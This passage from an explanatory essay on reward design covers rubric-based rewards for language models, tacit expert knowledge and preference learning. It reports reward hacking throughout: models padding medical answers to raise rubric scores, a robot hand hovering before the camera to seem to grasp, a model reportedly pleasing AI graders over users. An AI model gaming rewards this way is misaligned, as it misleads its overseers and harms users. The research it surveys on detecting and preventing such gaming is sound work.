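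They then sorted the same criteria, without rewording them, into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. In the warfarin example, one group might contain the warning and the rule against recommending a dose, with a combined weight of 9, and the other the explanation and the alternative, with a combined weight of 5. The answer that recommends a dose now fails the first group and scores 5/14 = 0.36 instead of 0.71. The answer that omits the warning also scores 0.36, down from 0.64.

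| How the model was trained | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model, no training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a limit that made answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, whereas grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is controlled evidence that summing the criteria contributes to the problem. It doesn't rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because most of the loss remained under every method of combining the criteria. Even with the best method, answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model. Adding material still raised the reward across groups, and few criteria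 penalised it.

In the second-to-last row, the verifier read the whole list and gave a single score. This worked as well as any grouping, just as a single verdict worked well for Rahman and colleagues in maths. A list of criteria may therefore be more useful as guidance for the verifier than as separate rewards.

When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, an answer had to meet every criterion at once. About two thirds of the batches of answers then received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them. Appropriateness was still 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5.

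The effect also varied by subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Of two judges comparing science answers without a rubric, one preferred the original model 1% of the time and the other 90%.

A model trained to imitate RubricHub's sample answers scored 66.3 for appropriateness, better than the original model. The medical material was therefore sound enough to imitate, and caused harm only when the model could optimise the score.

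### Criteria that penalise faults

If rubrics have too few criteria about faults, the obvious fix is to add more. Ryu and colleagues tried this in several ways on RubricHub's medical prompts. They then had GPT-5.4 compare each trained model's answers with the original model's, without giving it a rubric.

| Reward | Wins on RubricHub | Wins on HealthBench | Characters per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
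| Weighted sum | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| Two added criteria, for necessity and correctness | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| More weight on existing fault criteria | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| New criteria added throughout training | 10.6% | 22.1% | 8,736 |
| Coverage combined with precision (FORK) | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

The two added criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped, probably for two reasons. In a rubric with 26 other criteria of equal weight, they would account for only 7% of the reward. They are also all or nothing, so a model that cuts nine of its ten unnecessary sentences gets no more reward than one that cuts none.

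FORK, the method Ryu and colleagues propose, gives credit for each improvement. It splits the answer into sentences and measures *precision*, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. It then combines precision with coverage, the weighted share of criteria met, into an F1 score. A model in the previous section gamed this same measure by repeating a matching critique.

Suppose 16 of an answer's 20 sentences are necessary and correct, and the answer meets 80% of the rubric. Precision and coverage are both 0.8, so the reward is 0.8. The model then adds 20 more sentences, two of which are useful and raise coverage to 0.9. A weighted sum would increase the reward to 0.9. Under FORK, precision falls to 18/40 = 0.45 and the reward falls to 2 × (0.45 × 0.9) ÷ (0.45 + 0.9) = 0.6.

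FORK guards against repetition by giving each criterion one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences give the same warning, each gets a quarter, and the verifier may then judge all four unnecessary.

FORK met slightly fewer criteria than the weighted sum, 32.5% against 35.7%. A version of FORK that gave coverage a little more weight met 35.8%. The win rates probably make FORK look better than it is, because GPT-5.4 was told to rate correctness and conciseness, which are close to what FORK rewards. Rewarding the model whenever a verifier preferred its answer to the original model's led to nearly as high win rates, 65.4% and 71.6%, but that model met only 27.5% of the criteria.

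*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a stricter penalty. Each of its rewritten groups of criteria ends in a failure clause, which cancels all credit for the group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. When the researchers edited answers to recommend a needless, risky test, the weighted sum rose by only 0.3 points, while the reward with failure clauses fell by 5.8. In training, though, removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

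### Dropping criteria at random

A model can practise the same trick at every training step because the rubric never changes. If it learns that a tidy summary satisfies "well organised", it can put one in every answer. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. The training program scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so it can still compare them.

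GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, measured real progress on prompts from other collections. The table gives Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model, with and without 50% dropout.

| Test | Dropout | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hard HealthBench questions | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Hard HealthBench questions | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
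| Science research questions | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science research questions | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The gains were weaker or inconsistent in some smaller models, and in medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

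Yang, Guo and colleagues show why the effect is limited. Every criterion is equally likely to be dropped, so the same answers still score higher on average. Dropout only makes the signal noisier for answers whose advantage depends on one criterion, and it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same summary and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout drops similar criteria as a group, so the reward for the summary disappears half the time. This improved scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

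The table also suggests a simpler remedy: stopping training sooner. Without dropout, the best science score was 67.5, well above the late average of 57.4 with dropout. Knowing when to stop is hard because the verifier's scores keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need stronger judges. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. In their four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores.

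### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes before a model can learn them. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and improves it in rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should earn full marks despite a serious flaw.
2. The verifier checks that the answer does earn full marks, and a separate judge confirms the flaw.
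3. A repairer changes the criteria so that the answer loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the flaw and that the other valid ones are still there.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In the warfarin example, the attacker might write an answer that gives the warning, explains the bleeding risk, suggests paracetamol, and then adds that aspirin would be fine too. The original rubric gives this dangerous answer a perfect score. The repairer could add a criterion against recommending any painkiller that increases bleeding.

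The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, and repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. The average number of criteria hardly changed, rising from 4.4 to 4.7 in one test, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out a full answer.

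Repaired rubrics also led to better models. On a general benchmark that corrects for answer length, a 7-billion-parameter model won 28.9% of comparisons before training, 30.2% after training on unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% after training on repaired ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe this as indirect evidence of less gaming, because they didn't count how often the trained models exploited their rubrics.

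RubricArmor resembles the rounds of correction that Annett recommends for a task analysis, except that language models carry out every step. The judge has to detect a flaw before the repairer can fix it. If the judge fails to detect that aspirin is dangerous with warfarin, it will reject the attack and the loophole will stay in the rubric. A pharmacist could replace the judge and would only have to assess finished answers, which may be easier than thinking of every criterion in advance.

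## What can experts not put into subgoals?

Surgeons teach by explaining a procedure while they perform it, so researchers can count what they leave out. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They then interviewed each surgeon about the recording, using cognitive task analysis, and turned the answers into a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions. The table shows how much of the list each surgeon stated while teaching.

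| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steps: what to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps: how to do it | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions | 43% | 25% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues explain that with years of practice, people come to perform a skill without conscious awareness and lose access to its separate steps. But the study included only three surgeons, and the same three supplied the list. The list omits anything that none of them mentioned even in the interviews, so the real gaps could be larger. It may also include one surgeon's habits that the other two consider unnecessary, which would make the gaps look too large.

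*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) partly avoids this problem. It covers a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. The researchers filmed three surgeons teaching the procedure and interviewed three others to help list its 46 steps. On average, the teachers omitted 51% of the actions, 71% of the background knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

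In interviews, the teachers described an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44%) without prompts and 31 (66%) with prompts from the interviewer. A designer who interviewed only one of them would still miss about 15 steps. If three surgeons each left out a third of the steps independently, only about 4% of the steps would be missing from all three accounts. Their omissions probably aren't independent, though, because the same steps tend to become automatic for everyone who performs the operation often.

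The recovered knowledge helps people learn. In a 2013 meta-analysis of training based on cognitive task analysis, Tofel-Grehl and Feldon found an average benefit of about 0.87 standard deviations, which would put a typical trainee above roughly 81% of the comparison group. The benefit varied a lot with the interview method and the setting, and few studies were suitable for inclusion.

Even a complete list of decisions can include a judgement without specifying how to make it correctly. One of the 16 decisions in the colonoscopy study is "determine how much you can push without causing harm". The interviews established that surgeons make this decision, but the list doesn't specify how much force is safe. A designer could award a point for making the decision but couldn't use the list to check whether the agent had made it correctly.

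### Unsaid or unsayable?

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that an expert does not or cannot state. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. At a given lean, the cyclist has to steer a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

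The sociologist Harry Collins replied in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that much of this knowledge is merely unstated. People may keep it secret, assume their listeners already have it, or not realise that it matters. Collins had studied scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them succeeded from published papers alone. They needed contact with a laboratory that had already built one. Yet some of what they learned there, such as how short to keep one electrical lead, was easy to write down once somebody knew it mattered.

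Collins thinks balancing on a bicycle is tacit knowledge only because human brains and bodies are too slow to apply the rule, and that a machine could follow it. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent learned to balance without the rule, from a penalty for falling over. Collins thinks the knowledge that really can't be put into words comes from living among other people. Cycling through traffic, for instance, depends on conventions that change with the place and the situation.

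A reward designer can therefore recover some tacit knowledge by asking more questions, but needs other methods for the rest. It helps to look separately at steps experts do automatically, constraints they find too obvious to mention, judgements they make by recognition, and aims they form only during the work.

### Steps that have become automatic

Much of what the surgeons left out was technique, such as how to get the camera round a bend in the bowel. Interviewing and finer subdivision both help, because the interviewer can pause the recording at each step and ask what the surgeon's hands are doing. This takes time; Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analysing one procedure.

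Leaving out a technique may also matter less than it seems from the percentages. If an agent can't get past a bend without the right technique, a reward for finishing the examination already favours that technique, and leaving it out of the subgoals only slows learning. Leaving out a safeguard is more serious, because the agent loses no reward by ignoring it. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing each of three bends and loses 0.01 points per second. If pushing dangerously hard saves 20 seconds at each bend, the agent gains 0.6 points in total. No surgeon would consider doing this, but training would favour it. Similarly, the robot that scratched a patient's itch with over 3,000 newtons received a high score.

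A designer with little interview time should therefore use it to ask about checks and decisions, and let the agent find its own technique where it can practise safely. But the surgeons in the cricothyrotomy study omitted decisions most often.

### Constraints too obvious to mention

Surgeons who forget to describe a movement would still agree that it is part of the operation, but nobody thinks of "don't unplug the next patient's monitor" as part of giving a drug. Leahy and Siu point out that such expectations usually concern how to reach a goal, so a description of the goal doesn't include them. They suggest looking for these expectations in research on people who are still learning them, such as infants, or who may not share them, such as some neurodivergent people. Their own list includes the expectations that people tell the truth, move efficiently and adjust their behaviour when conditions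 change.

Asking an expert to list every such constraint won't work, because the list has no end. Experts are much better at noticing when a plan violates one. A nurse who would never think to mention the monitor would immediately object to a plan to unplug it. Splitting the task into smaller steps doesn't help much, since the constraint applies to all of them. Adding constraints helps, especially broad ones. "Don't touch other patients' equipment" covers the monitor and many things the designer hasn't thought of.

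Leahy and Siu's list also includes the legal principle that everything not forbidden is allowed. People apply this principle alongside many other expectations, but a reward function includes only the expectations its designer wrote down. If unplugging the monitor frees a socket and saves time, and the reward function doesn't penalise it, training will favour it.

### Judgements made by recognition

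In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his co-workers interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the commanders mostly hadn't compared options. They recognised the situation as a familiar type, thought of one action, imagined how it would turn out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem.

In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant who led a crew into a house with what looked like a kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it barely responded. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor where they had been standing collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception, but when interviewed, recalled some ordinary cues. The living room was too hot for a kitchen fire of that size, and the fire was too quiet.

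An interview can recover cues like these after the event, but not the experience needed to interpret them. "Too hot" means hotter than the lieutenant expected from many earlier fires. A designer could replace this with a rule, such as withdrawing the crew if the room reaches 60°C, but the right temperature depends on the house, the fire and the crew's equipment. An agent penalised when the room exceeds that temperature might cool the living room and leave the crew above the burning basement. A constraint against keeping people inside before someone has located the fire would be harder to game, but the designer would probably think of it only after hearing this story.

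People can also be wrong about which cues they used. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A designer who built a reward from their explanations would have rewarded knit or sheerness, which did not affect their choices.

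Finally, a judgement can feel like recognition and still be unreliable. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agree that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had enough practice with feedback. Fire commanders often get this feedback within minutes, but someone who chooses between research projects may wait years for it and never learns how the rejected projects would have gone.

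### Aims that take shape during the work

Sometimes experts haven't settled on what they want. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners who were setting up automatic checks on a language model's answers. They needed criteria to grade the answers, but they kept changing the criteria as they graded, because they learned what they cared about by reading the answers. The researchers called this *criteria drift*.

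An interview before the work starts cannot capture an aim like this, and dividing the work into finer subgoals makes the problem worse, because it fixes more decisions that the expert would have changed. Suppose a scientist plans five experiments and learns from the second that the question was a poor one. The scientist would stop and reconsider. An agent that earns a point per experiment would lose 3 points by stopping, so it would run the rest. Broad constraints, such as a budget or a rule against fabricating data, usually still apply when the aim changes. For everything else, the designer has to keep the expert involved and revise the reward as the work proceeds.

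### Showing instead of telling

Experts who can't describe a skill can often demonstrate it. An agent can copy the recorded behaviour or infer a reward function that would explain it. Leahy and Siu recommend demonstrations and job shadowing for expectations that even experts don't state, and cite work on scheduling in labour wards and on defending ships against missiles. They are most interested in methods that learn the constraints behind a demonstration instead of its exact movements, because an agent could then reach the goal in a different way when circumstances change. However, it is harder for people to check what an agent will do under a set of constraints than to check a single path.

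Demonstrations work best for steps that experts do automatically, because the recording includes movements the expert forgot to mention. They can also convey obvious constraints. If a nurse never unplugs a monitor, that is evidence that nurses shouldn't. But the recording doesn't show why the nurse did something. A nurse may read the chart before fetching the drug because the sequence matters, or because the chart is nearer.

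Recordings also show only the situations that arose. If a nurse would withhold a blood-pressure tablet from a patient who felt faint, but none of the 200 recorded patients did, the recordings don't show that rule. An agent that only copies the recordings has no particular reason to exploit this gap, though it may behave badly in unfamiliar situations. An agent that infers a reward function from the recordings and then maximises it can game that function like any other.

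### Comparing whole results

An expert can say which of two attempts at a task is better instead of demonstrating the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person compared about 900 pairs of short video clips, and a model trained on those choices supplied the reward, so nobody had to write a reward function for a backflip.

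Comparing attempts suits judgements made by recognition, because the person doesn't have to explain them. It can also follow changing aims, as long as the person keeps comparing new attempts. But each comparison gives the agent little information. If an expert prefers one of two recorded colonoscopies, the agent doesn't learn which of the 26 steps made the difference, so it may need a great many comparisons.

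Comparisons also reward whatever looks good to the judge. The same team tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Subgoals would have helped, because a sensor could have checked whether the hand was touching the object. A judge who sees only the finished work can't detect a false record or a skipped check that left no trace.

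### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the written reward function but changes how the agent uses it. Designers usually write a reward function with a particular practice environment in mind. The method assumes that they chose one that leads to good behaviour there, and makes no such assumption about other environments. In symbols:

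P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward that an agent would earn in the practice environment by maximising the written reward. β describes how reliably the designer chooses a good reward function. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward, and the agent plans cautiously across all of them.

Suppose a designer gives the drug-giving agent 10 points per dose and tests it on a ward where nobody is faint. On a new ward, the agent meets a faint patient. An ordinary agent gives the dose and gets 10 points. An agent using inverse reward design treats the true value of that dose as unknown, because the designer would have written the same reward function whether it was 10, 0 or −100. If those three values are equally likely, giving the dose is worth an average of −30 points. Withholding it is worth 0, so the agent withholds it or, if possible, asks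 a nurse.

In the paper's main example, an agent trained to cross grass and dirt encounters lava, which was absent from the practice environment. An agent that takes the reward function literally may walk through the lava, while one that uses inverse reward design goes around it. If applied to a task analysis, the method would treat anything the expert left out as having unknown value instead of no value, provided that the practice environment gave the designer no reason to think about it.

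The agent can be too cautious. If no patient on the practice ward had a beard, the same reasoning would lead it to withhold tablets from patients with beards, unless somebody told it that beards don't matter. The agent must also be able to detect what is new. If its sensors can't distinguish faint patients from sleepy ones, the difference won't make it cautious.

The method also relies on the written reward working in the practice environment, and some of the reward functions in Booth and colleagues' study failed even in the easiest layout. If a reward function has a loophole in the practice environment, the method treats the resulting bad behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted. A lower β weakens that inference, but the agent then also learns less from sound reward functions.

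### Can a model supply the judgement?

Comparing whole results takes a lot of experts' time, so a model that could predict their judgements would be useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research, where no program can check the answer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one at least two points above the other.

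Judging by their scores, other researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. This is only narrowly better than chance, because random guessing on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tries out of 20. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing.

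Baig and colleagues found one reason for the low scores. The judges had instructions not to focus on how well each proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But when both proposals came from the same question, the models' explanations relied on that question 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points. According to the researchers' online post about *TASTE*, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the same-question pairs. An agent trained to score well with such a judge would learn to repeat the question in its proposals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate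 highly, even if that isn't what the user wanted.

Examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some models. The models often used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of what made a proposal good. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

Before the discussions, the experts agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, and the two-point gap raised it further. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% to different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal. Anyone writing a rubric with fixed weights would have to decide before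 training how much importance, tractability and novelty should each count, which the experts had not agreed on.

The comparison between the models and the researchers is also uneven. One reader of the online post objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models couldn't, and Baig agreed that "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage" would describe the human standard more precisely. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The test measures agreement with researchers, so it can't show whether the proposals they preferred would have led to better research.

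Models do much better when a measured score defines success. Anthropic had AI agents develop methods for reducing ten well-understood faults in language models, and their best methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared how efficiently models and 24 experts chose experiments on fixed research problems. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best experts to reach the same score.

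Choosing the problem seems to be harder. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compared models' research proposals with what scientists went on to publish, and found that the models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this measure counts a good idea as a miss if no scientist published it.
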